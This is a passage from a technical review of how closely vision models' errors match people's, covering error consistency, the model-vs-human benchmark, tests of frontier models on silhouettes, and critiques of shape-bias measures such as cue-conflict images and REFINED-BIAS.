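If the person is the first system, the factor is 0.32 / 0.26, or 1.23, so a κ of 0.31 corresponds to copying 25% of the outcomes. If the model is the first system, the same κ corresponds to copying 44%. The factor is 1 when the first system is right half the time, so the paper recommends making the task hard enough that people get half the items right.

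As a compromise, it recommends at least 1,000 trials per system and an accuracy of around 75%, which keeps participants motivated, and no more than 90%. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, 400 trials still left an interval about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines on model-vs-human, a benchmark in which both sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. The intervals were wider when accuracy was very high or very low, and estimates of κ from small samples also tended to be too low.

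Klein and colleagues then recomputed the benchmark's scores for 52 networks with confidence intervals. People still agreed more with each other than with the models, and the team concluded that the human-machine gap is "probably real". Differences between models were much less certain, and the intervals of neighboring models in the ranking always overlapped. The overall order was fairly stable, though. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones, so about 94% of model pairs kept their order. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain and to behavior, the intervals were so wide that any of the top ten models could have been second best. The team had to estimate those intervals with the copying model because nobody had stored the individual responses.

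Two models whose intervals overlap may still differ in how human-like they are. All the models classified the same images, so one can bootstrap the difference between two models directly, which Athreya and Malladi (2026) point out in *More Accurate, Less Human* would be a more sensitive test. But resampling images doesn't account for the choice of participants. In the silhouette data they use, κ between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so a different group of ten people might have produced a noticeably different human ceiling.

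### From shared errors to a shared strategy

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency to find out whether two systems use the same strategy. They call shared errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for using the same strategy. They give the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which work differently but always return the same sorted list.

A more common problem in image experiments is that some images are harder than others. Suppose that half the images are clear and half are badly blurred, and that two systems each get every clear image right and 60% of the blurred ones, with independent failures on the blurred images. Each has an accuracy of 80%, so chance overlap is 0.68. They agree on all the clear images and 52% of the blurred ones, so observed overlap is 0.76 and κ is 0.25, even though all they share is that blur makes the task harder for them.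 The model-vs-human benchmark reduces this problem by computing κ separately for each strength of each distortion, although images still differ in difficulty within one strength.

Shared errors are also probably not strictly necessary for a shared strategy. Two clerks who add columns of figures by the same method, and err only through slips of the pen, will get different sums wrong. Their κ will be near zero even though they use the same strategy. People in image experiments make such slips too, when their attention lapses or they press the wrong key. And if one system makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the other one does.

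Two systems may also fail on different images because they receive different input. In the model-vs-human experiments, people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, too short to take in much fine detail, while the networks received every pixel. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images before giving them to a model from the CLIP family. This raised the model's average κ with people from 0.28 to 0.37 without retraining. The average κ between people was 0.43.

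This undermined an earlier attempt to infer a model's strategy from its errors. Imagen, a model built to generate images, had set a record for human-like errors with a κ of 0.31, and some researchers suspected that learning to generate images was the reason. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the images in the same way for the CLIP-type model, which does not generate images, its κ rose to 0.35.

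### Does κ really separate errors from accuracy?

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, object that κ still depends on accuracy and on the decoder, their term for the readout. They derive an upper limit on κ, (1 − d)² / (1 + d²), that depends only on d, the gap in accuracy between the two systems. For a gap of 0.1 the limit is 0.80, which is looser than the 0.62 found above because it covers every pair of accuracies with that gap. When they reanalyzed the line-drawing data, κ was low wherever the gap was large. So training a model on more data may raise its κ just because its accuracy gets closer to people's.

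Qian and colleagues object to the decoder that Geirhos and colleagues used to convert a network's 1,000 ImageNet categories into the experiment's 16. It averaged the probabilities of the fine categories within each broad one, which, according to Qian and colleagues, made the networks heavily favor some answers on line drawings. Two networks that answer "clock" whenever an image is unclear will both be right about the clocks and wrong about nearly everything else, so they will share many errors even if their representations have little in common. When Qian and colleagues replaced this decoder with a classifier trained on the 16 categories, the κ values changed and largely agreed with their own measure, decision variable correlation, which compares the evidence behind each decision.

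How much this matters depends on the question. Predictions of where a finished system will fail should take its readout's biases into account, because users will encounter them, but a comparison of representations should first give every system an equally good readout.

Athreya and Malladi defend κ against the charge about accuracy by rewriting it:

κ = 2 × covariance / (1 − chance)

The covariance between the model's record and people's success rate on each image measures whether the model tends to fail on the same images as people. Accuracy determines only the average of the model's record, and they argue that the covariance can still vary at a given accuracy. They point to models that recognize silhouettes more accurately than people do. Most of these models fall below the human ceiling for κ, but a few reach it.

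This answers part of the objection. High accuracy alone can't produce a high κ, and models of equal accuracy can differ widely in κ. But the covariance can vary only within limits, which narrow to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The models in question could reach the human ceiling partly because people were right about only 72% of the silhouettes, which left many errors to share. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves written that κ corrects for accuracy but is not independent of it.

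Wolff and colleagues calculated that, across the whole model-vs-human benchmark, the highest average κ a model could have with the participants is 0.674, which would require an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible κ falls to 0. They think this trade-off is more than an artifact, because a machine that outperforms people must be using features that people do not use. But a machine could also outperform people by using the same features with less noise, and Klein and colleagues warn that a model may score as less human merely because it is more accurate.

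Leaving out the conditions with large accuracy gaps would give each model a different set of conditions, so the scores would no longer be comparable. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) instead groups the conditions by how much they lower people's accuracy relative to undistorted images. It then compares models with people within each group, using the agreement between people as the reference. This keeps human difficulty roughly constant, though the models' accuracies, and so their limits on κ, can still differ. In the hardest group, people were guessing, and even their agreement with each other collapsed. The easiest images produced too few errors for misclassification agreement to be informative. Error patterns are therefore most useful for conditions of intermediate difficulty, where people make many errors but are not guessing.

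## How human the errors of vision models are

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency (κ) and found that the errors of image networks had much more in common with each other than with the errors of people. They compared ten people with sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to a 152-layer ResNet.

Each person saw an image briefly and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. There were 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the surface texture of another. For a car covered in bear fur, for example, the right answer would be "car". The researchers also used older data from two people who viewed ordinary photographs.

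For all three types of altered image, κ was higher between networks than between people. Architecture made little difference. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in design and depth. Between networks and people, κ was close to zero for the line drawings and the cue-conflict images. It was higher for silhouettes, the only images for which networks with better ImageNet accuracy also made more human-like errors. For ordinary photographs, networks with better ImageNet accuracy made less human-like errors, but people and networks got about 96% of those photographs right, which left few errors to compare.

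Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. The low κ values are weaker evidence for this than they look. People named the shape in about 78% of the cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 in only 18%. With accuracies that far apart, κ can't exceed about 0.12, so ResNet-50's score of 0.068 is more than half the maximum. The accuracy gap is itself good evidence of a different strategy, because ResNet-50 classified these images mostly by texture, but κ adds little to that evidence. Better networks agreed more with people on only one type of altered image, silhouettes, which was also the only type that left room for more agreement. People averaged 75% on silhouettes and ResNet-50 54%, which allows a κ of up to about 0.55.

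The measured agreement between networks is more reliable because their accuracies were similar. However, the decoder that Qian and colleagues criticized may have inflated it, at least on the line drawings.

### A model of the brain with ordinary errors

One of the networks, CORnet-S, was designed to model the brain. Its designers tested hundreds of architectures on the Brain-Score benchmark and called the result "the current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition. CORnet-S is recurrent, meaning its layers process the image several times and feed their results back, as brain areas do. It predicted the activity of neurons well and also captured how long monkeys' brains take to recognize an object.

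Geirhos and colleagues compared CORnet-S's errors on the cue-conflict images with those of people and of ResNet-50, a network that has no recurrence and was not designed to resemble a brain.

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S and ResNet-50 each got about 230 of the 1,280 images right, and a κ of 0.711 implies that roughly 175 of these were the same images. If the models' errors had been independent, about 40 would have been the same. The line drawings and silhouettes gave similar results.

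The limit of about 0.12 applies to CORnet-S as well, so its low κ with people isn't very informative. We learn more from its close match with ResNet-50, which shows that the brain-like design of CORnet-S hardly affected which images it got wrong. Across the other networks too, the Brain-Score measures were at most weakly related to κ.

This is a dissociation between representation and behavior in a model that people used and admired, unlike the constructed cases, in which someone adjusted a network until its scores diverged. It is less striking than it could have been, because ResNet-50 did about as well as CORnet-S on several Brain-Score measures.

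### What more training data changed

The networks of 2020 had each learned from about a million images. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, asked whether larger training sets, newer architectures or different training objectives would help. They collected 85,120 responses from 90 people on 17 types of altered image, including sketches, blur, noise, rotation and reduced contrast, and tested 52 models. These data became the model-vs-human benchmark.

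The gap in accuracy was closing, and the best models did as well as people or better on most of the 17 types. But a gap in κ remained, and the two measures ranked the models very differently.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 70% | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 56% | 0.208 |
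| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1 million | 50% | 0.240 |
| AlexNet | 1 million | 43% | 0.165 |

The average κ between people is 0.43. Noisy Student, which was trained partly on labels generated by another network, was the most accurate model by a wide margin, but its errors were hardly more human-like than AlexNet's. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, made ResNet-50 less accurate on these images but its errors more human-like. Self-supervised networks behaved much like ordinary supervised ones.

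More data usually helped, but the amount of data alone can't explain CLIP's lead over Noisy Student. To find the cause, Geirhos and colleagues had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, which brought no real improvement on any measure. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 instead of a vision transformer also did poorly. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining CLIP's training objective with the right architecture.

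The average over 17 types also hides a difference between two groups. On five types (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ almost perfectly. CLIP and SWSL even agreed more with people about sketches than with standard networks. On the other twelve types, the models had become more accurate than people, and the more accurate models were no more human-like.

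Accuracy limits how high κ can be, which probably explains part of this split. The limit rises as a model's accuracy approaches people's and falls once the model is more accurate than they are. Klein and colleagues add that two people in these data tend to be closer in accuracy than a person and a model are, so we would expect κ to be higher between people anyway.

If people and models differ because they learned different things, models that learned from the same images should make similar errors. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by comparing the effect of the training set with that of the architecture. κ between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two architectures trained on ImageNet, was 0.56 to 0.74 across five types of image. κ between ResNet-50 and a copy trained on images whose textures had been replaced by those of paintings was 0.09 to 0.67. It was lower than the first pair's on all five types,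 though only slightly on silhouettes. They suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts, meaning features that work on those images but not elsewhere. That would also explain why CORnet-S, which was trained on ImageNet too, made errors similar to ResNet-50's.

Model accuracy has continued to improve. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced synthetic distortions that were probably absent even from huge training sets of web images, and the best models matched or slightly surpassed people on them. Lower accuracy is therefore no longer the main difference between good vision models and people on distorted images.

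### Mild and severe distortions

Xu and colleagues compared models with people separately at different levels of human difficulty. To grade a distortion at a given strength, they used the log odds of a right answer, which are ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) for a person with accuracy *a*. The score is

Δ = (mean log odds with the distortion − mean log odds without it) / standard deviation without it

A more negative score means a harder condition. Scores can be compared across distortions that look nothing alike. For example, a certain level of blurring is about as hard as a certain level of high-pass filtering, which keeps fine detail and removes everything coarser. Fitting a mixture of bell curves to the scores gave four groups, roughly corresponding to images that are almost undistorted, mildly distorted, severely distorted and unrecognizable.

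The study covered 31 models and 14 types of alteration. For each model, the researchers averaged its κ and its misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A ratio of 1 means the model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

Under mild distortion, convolutional networks and image-text models such as CLIP made more human-like errors than vision transformers. Under severe distortion, the errors of vision transformers were about as human-like as those of image-text models, and those of convolutional networks were less so. (The paper's introduction swaps transformers and convolutional networks, but its results and abstract agree with the pattern given here.) The exceptions were mildly blurred images, where transformers' errors were more human-like than those of convolutional networks, and very low contrast, where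 convolutional networks still did well. No model came close to the level of agreement between people under either mild or severe distortion.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a mildly distorted image keeps both the object's shape and its texture, so a network that relies on texture can agree with a person who relies on shape. Severe distortion destroys the fine detail that such a network depends on.

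Accuracy could again be part of the explanation. Transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on undistorted images, and being too accurate lowers the highest possible κ. Under severe blur and noise, the κ of convolutional networks fell almost to zero, which is inevitable when a network gets nearly everything wrong. But their misclassification agreement, which a gap in accuracy doesn't limit in the same way, was also very low under severe distortion, so the fall in κ is probably not only an artifact of low accuracy.

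It is less clear that architecture is responsible, because the models also differed in training data. The convolutional networks and most of the transformers were trained on ImageNet, while the image-text models were trained on much larger collections of captioned pictures.

The choice of measure can also change which model's errors look more human, even when the models and images stay the same. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) compared four vision transformers with one ResNet on cue-conflict images. The transformers were closer to people by κ and in which categories they most often got wrong, but the ResNet was closer in which categories it mistook for which. Because the comparison included only one convolutional network, it is weak evidence about the two architectures in general.

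### Frontier models and 80 silhouettes

Most of the models described so far are old or small by current standards. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on four tasks from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people group the parts of a scene into wholes. Of these models, 23 were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, seven were open vision-language models, and 15 were image encoders, such as ResNet-50 and CLIP, from which the researchers took only the representation.

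| Task | Items | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a silhouette | 80 | Answers of ten people |
| Pick the odd one out of three colors | 120 | Judgments of 20 people |
| Count the colors in a scatterplot | 40 | People can handle about 6 to 12 |
| Pick the odd one out of three objects | 500 | People's most common choice in THINGS |

Only the silhouettes come with the item-by-item human answers that κ requires. They are half of the set that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2020, and the answers come from the same ten people. The closed models saw each silhouette with a list of the 16 categories and answered in words. The encoders needed a readout, so the researchers averaged each encoder's representations of the other 80 silhouettes by category and assigned each test silhouette to the category with the nearest average. With this readout, ResNet-50 got 74% right, compared with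 54% in 2020. The readout probably accounts for much of the difference, although the two tests didn't use exactly the same images.

People got 72% of the silhouettes right, and 34 of the 45 models did better. But only four of those 34 reached the human ceiling of 0.489 for κ. The median κ of the other 30 was 78% of that ceiling.

| | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
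| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| *Pairs of people* | *71.9%* | *0.489* |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |

Across all 45 models, accuracy and κ had a rank correlation of only 0.38. For example, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 all got 81.2% right, but their κ values were 0.329, 0.432 and 0.460. Newer models were not reliably more human-like either. From Opus 4.6 to its two successors, κ dropped, and nothing in the study explains why.

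The evidence that four models have reached human agreement rests on very few errors per model. Opus 4.6 got 18 silhouettes wrong. GPT-5.4-Pro gave no usable answer for six, which the researchers excluded, and got 11 of the remaining 74 wrong. Its κ is only 0.004 above the ceiling, so a change in one answer could have put it below. Even for Opus 4.6, the confidence interval includes the ceiling, and Athreya and Malladi describe the result as parity with people, not superiority. The highest of 45 noisy scores will also usually be somewhat too high, so the leaders' scores would probably drop a little on a new set of silhouettes.

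The ceiling depends on ten people who differed widely. The κ between each person and the other nine ranged from 0.313 to 0.616, with an average of 0.487. Opus 4.6 would be one of the most typical members of the group by this measure, but 34 of the 45 models, including ResNet-50, scored higher than the least typical person. Saying that a model is within the human range is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that it reaches the human average.

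Wolff and colleagues point out that a model may agree with each participant more than the participants agree with each other. This doesn't necessarily make the model more human than a person, because it could happen if the model shares the errors that most people make but has none of their individual lapses of attention.

The data make it plausible that a few frontier models fail on roughly the same silhouettes as people, about as consistently as two people do. They are too sparse to rank those four models. We also can't infer from them how models do on other kinds of image, and silhouettes are a favorable case. Networks already agreed with people better on silhouettes than on line drawings in 2020, and silhouettes were among the five image types on which larger training sets narrowed the gap in 2021. Parity would be more surprising on the twelve types where models had overtaken people and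 the gap stayed wide.

The other three tasks in the battery give further reason for caution, because a model that did well on one task often did not do well on another. Rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Opus 4.6, which led on silhouettes, matched people's choice of the odd object in 40% of trios, compared with 39% for always picking the first picture. GPT-5.5 scored highest on that task, at 56%. Among the encoders, DINOv2, a self-supervised network, was best at picking the odd color, while CLIP was best at picking the odd object but unremarkable with colors. None of the seven open vision-language models did better on objects than guessing by position. In the counting task, people become less accurate once there are more than about 6 to 12 colors, and no family of models reproduced this pattern.

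Other recent tests of vision-language models compare types of error or difficulty instead of single errors. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that recent models seldom omit an important object from a scene description after recognizing it, a mistake that older models made more often. *DistortBench* (2026) asked models and people to identify how an image had been distorted. People recognized the smeared look left by noise removal 83% of the time, whereas the models averaged 26%. Rotation was easy for both people and models, and some changes to color and brightness were hard for both. The human figures come from three people and 256 images, an average of fewer than ten for each of the 27 distortions, so only large differences like the one for noise removal mean much.

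## Shape, texture and what a shape-bias score shows

Shown a cue-conflict image of a cat covered in elephant skin, people usually answer "cat" and standard convolutional networks usually answer "elephant". Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created these images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, when many researchers assumed that networks recognize objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

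Networks did badly on silhouettes and line drawings, which was already evidence against this assumption. But such pictures look so unlike the training photographs that a network could fail on them even if it relied on shape. Cue-conflict images reduce this problem because they still contain natural-looking texture.

### Making and scoring a cue-conflict image

The images come from style transfer, which uses a trained network to combine the shape of one picture with the texture of another. To capture the shape, the program records the network's activations for the first picture, which depend on what appears where. To capture the texture, it records only how strongly pairs of filters respond together across the whole second picture, which discards the locations. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image until that image reproduces both sets of measurements.

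Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, both evenly divided among 16 categories. The animal textures were mostly patches of skin or fur, and the artifact textures were often crowds of the same object, such as many bottles side by side. All four networks in the study had classified all of these pictures correctly. The researchers used the pictures to make the 1,280 cue-conflict images that the error-consistency study reused in 2020. They told participants that there was no right or wrong answer, and their instructions did not mention shape or texture.

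Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network names the shape in 20 of 100 images, the texture in 60, and something else in 20. Its shape bias is 20 / 80, or 25%, because the score excludes the last 20 images.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

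To find out whether the architecture or the training images were responsible, the researchers made a second version of ImageNet in which each photograph had the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can learn to use shape if the training images require it.

Classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs apparently doesn't require using an object's overall shape. The researchers also tested BagNets, which combine only small patches of an image and so cannot use overall shape. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. For the stylized images, the figure was only 10%, even after training on them.

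### Closing the gap in shape bias

By 2023, some models had reached the human level. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion adjustable weights. The three text-to-image models tested in the paper scored higher, with 92% for Parti, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 99% for Imagen. Individual people ranged from 92% to 99%.

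An image generator doesn't output categories, so the researchers had to devise a way to get them. For Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added noise to the test image and had the model remove it 16 times, each time with a prompt that named a different category, such as "A bad photo of a cat". They took the category whose reconstruction came closest to the original image as the model's answer.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that learning to remove noise makes a model depend on coarse structure. When they added similar noise to the training images of a ResNet-50, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. Wolff and colleagues later raised shape bias without any training, by changing only the test images. Shrinking the images to Imagen's input size raised the shape bias of a large CLIP-type model from 60% to 91%, and blurring them raised it to 96%. Both changes remove fine texture and leave most of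 the shape, so Imagen's small input may explain its shape bias as well as its human-like errors.

The wording given to a model also affects its shape bias. CLIP usually classifies a picture by averaging over 80 phrasings of each category name. Its shape bias was 57% with this method and 80% with a single phrasing. In *Can we talk models into seeing the world differently?* (2025), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues explored how far prompts can change the shape bias of vision-language models.

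A different approach imitates how children's eyesight develops. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that began blurred, low in contrast and nearly colorless, then gradually became clear. The full schedule represented the first 25 years of life. On a set of 1.5 million photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34%. The strictest version of the schedule raised this to 90%, close to the 88% average for children aged four to six, but reduced accuracy somewhat. A milder version raised shape bias to 70% and slightly improved accuracy.

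Contrast mattered more here than blur, which researchers had usually credited for improvements of this kind. Shape bias was 73% with only the contrast schedule, 41% with only the blur schedule, and 85% with all three schedules together. The order of the stages also mattered, since shuffling them in time lowered the network's shape bias.

Researchers still use cue-conflict images. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), Gowda, Jain and colleagues found that using frozen language models to guide the training of image classifiers shifted the classifiers' choices from texture toward shape.

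### Does a human-like shape bias bring human-like errors?

In the supplement to their 2020 paper on error consistency, Geirhos and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three networks trained to different degrees on stylized images. On cue-conflict images, the networks with more shape bias made more human-like errors.

| Shape bias | κ with people |
|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% | 0.068 |
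| 34.7% | 0.098 |
| 81.4% | 0.195 |

Between two people, κ was 0.331.

This result comes partly from the scoring. The analysis counts the shape category as the right answer, so a network that names the shape more often gets closer to people's accuracy, which raises the highest κ it can reach. For ResNet-50 that limit was about 0.12. If the most shape-biased network named the shape in half of the images, its limit would be about 0.45. Its κ of 0.195 would then be a smaller share of its limit than ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 was of its own.

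The two measures also depend on different images. People named the shape in about 78% of the cue-conflict images. Their shape bias was 96%, so they must have named the texture in about 3% and something else in about 19%. The shape-bias formula leaves out that 19%, but those images account for most of people's errors and so largely determine κ. Two systems could both have a shape bias of 96% and fail to recognize entirely different images.

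Later studies measured shape bias on cue-conflict images and κ across all 17 types of altered image in the model-vs-human benchmark. The figures below for OpenCLIP and for people's accuracy and κ come from Wolff and colleagues, and the rest come from Jaini and colleagues.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
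| ResNet-50, noise in training and test | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |
| ViT-L | 42% | 73% | 0.21 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 phrasings | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, one phrasing | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |
| *People* | *96%* | *72%* | *0.43* |

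Across the twelve model entries, shape bias and κ have a rank correlation of about 0.56. This describes the relationship only roughly, because some entries are the same network tested in different ways. But those entries are the most informative, because they show what happens when shape bias changes and the network's weights do not.

In two of these cases, shape bias rose while the model's errors became less human-like. Using one phrasing instead of 80 raised CLIP's shape bias by 23 points and lowered its κ slightly. Adding noise to the test images raised the shape bias of the noise-trained ResNet-50 by 21 points and lowered its κ from 0.24 to 0.18. In the third case, blurring the images for OpenCLIP raised both its shape bias and its κ.

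Accuracy may explain the difference. The single phrasing and the added noise moved the models' accuracy away from people's 72%, while blurring moved OpenCLIP's closer to it. Blurring may also have made the model's input more like what the participants could see in a brief glance.

Wolff and colleagues found that as they blurred the images more, OpenCLIP's shape bias kept rising, but κ peaked and then fell. Most of the other models they tested followed the same general pattern. So a human-like shape bias does tend to come with more human-like errors, but raising it doesn't reliably make errors more human-like, and the errors still need to be measured separately.

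### Leaking cues and a misleading ratio

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the images and the formula are both flawed. Style transfer separates shape from texture according to a network's activations, which need not match what people mean by the two words. If this worked, networks that recognize a category well from silhouettes and edges should also recognize it well from the shape cue. But accuracy on the shape cue was related to accuracy on edges and not on silhouettes, so the cue seems to capture local contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the texture cue was also related to accuracy on the pure shapes, which suggests that the textures contain some shape information.

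Style transfer doesn't control how visible each cue is, either. In one image, elephant skin hides the shape of a keyboard almost completely. A system that answers "elephant" may be responding to the only clearly visible cue, without having a general texture bias.

To test how recognizable the cues are, the researchers asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture in images from the original set and from REFINED-BIAS, their replacement for it. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance like Cohen's κ but covers more than two people and compares the labels they chose.

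| Images | Agreement on shape | Agreement on texture |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The 0.29 makes the human score harder to interpret. People rarely name the texture in cue-conflict images, but they often can't agree on what the texture is even when asked directly. Part of their 96% shape bias may therefore reflect textures they can't recognize rather than a preference for shape.

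The shape-bias formula can give two models the same score even when one recognizes both shape and texture far better. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a model that names them in 80% and 20%. A model's shape bias can also rise just because it has become worse at recognizing texture.

Kim and colleagues found an example of this by storing ResNets' numbers at lower and lower precision, down to 2 bits, which gradually ruins a network. Shape bias on the cue-conflict images increased even as accuracy on ordinary photographs fell and the networks became less sensitive to both shape and texture.

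A third objection is that the score depends on which answers the test allows. An ImageNet network has 1,000 categories, but the test considers only 16. If the network's first choice is "rabbit", which isn't one of the 16, and its second is "cat", the test may record "cat". Averaged over the convolutional networks in the study, the first choice among all categories matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With only the 16 categories allowed, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of about 16% with the full list and 40% with the short one.

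### Measuring shape and texture separately

REFINED-BIAS has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglasses, are easy to recognize by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries, by texture. Instead of making the cues compete, the test presents each in a form as pure as possible and records how highly the network ranks the right category among all its possible answers. First place earns 1 point, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The average over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. One can still calculate a preference:

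shape preference = shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

The ratio still has the same weakness, but the two sensitivities now appear next to it. A network with sensitivities of 0.08 and 0.02 has the same preference as one with 0.8 and 0.2, but readers can see that the first recognizes very little.

By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images, so its well-known texture bias almost disappears. The two tests also give different results for adversarial training, which increases the preference for shape on the cue-conflict images but has no significant effect on it on REFINED-BIAS.

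Kim and colleagues take this second disagreement as support for their benchmark, because they expected adversarial training to affect neither cue. This is weak validation, because researchers can't easily use a test to correct their expectations if they judge the test by whether it confirms them. The statistical comparison is also weak, because some types of training were represented by only three networks.

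REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network recognizes each cue alone, but a network that recognizes both may still follow one of them whenever they conflict. The shape and texture images also come from different categories, so part of any difference between the two sensitivities may reflect how easy the categories are to recognize.

Another method is to weaken one cue and measure how much a network's predictions change. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Kim and colleagues cite it in support of their own result for ResNet-50, but object that it doesn't fully account for low-level texture cues and still relies on a ratio. Weakening a cue tests whether a network needs it. A network might do well without texture and still follow texture when shape indicates a different class, so this finding and the original one could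 both be true.

### Recognizing a whole shape

A network can also score well on shape bias by using fragments of an outline, such as an ear or a wheel, without processing how the parts fit together. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. Both pictures contain the same patches, so a network can tell the objects apart only by how the patches are arranged.

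A network's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it recognizes both objects. With nine possible categories, guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81.

Across 86 models, the configural shape score had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. But training on stylized images, adversarial training, and silencing all but the most active units in each layer increased shape bias considerably, with little or no effect on the configural shape score. These methods seem to make a network use texture less without teaching it to combine distant parts.

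Accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't predict the score well, either. A vision transformer trained on labeled images got 76% of ImageNet photographs right and 24% of the anagram pairs. SigLIP, a contrastive image-text model of the same size, got 75% of the photographs and 78% of the pairs. The best models approached human performance.

To check that high scores depend on combining distant parts, the researchers altered DINOv2, a transformer that got 61% of the pairs right. Its score fell sharply when each patch in a middle layer could exchange information only with its near neighbors, but hardly changed when each patch could exchange information only with distant ones.

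Lu and colleagues found a similar gap between shape bias and shape recognition with a test called IllusionBench, in which the elements of a scene together form an abstract shape. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images recognized 14% of the hidden shapes, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A model trained with the strictest version of Lu and colleagues' developmental method recognized 36%. Two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, recognized 15% and 21%, even when prompted to look for a shape.

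A model can recognize whole shapes well and still not make human-like errors. SigLIP did very well on the anagrams, but in Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, which shows models just the outline, its κ was only 0.365, well below the human ceiling. Its high accuracy can't explain the low κ, which could have been as high as about 0.66 at that accuracy. SigLIP's successes correlated at 0.53 with the share of people who got each silhouette right, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6.

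### What the original images still detect

None of these objections changes the 2018 study's finding that people and ResNet-50 gave systematically different answers for the same images. If ResNet-50 can easily classify a texture that people can't identify, it is using information that people don't use, even if "preference" is the wrong word for that difference.

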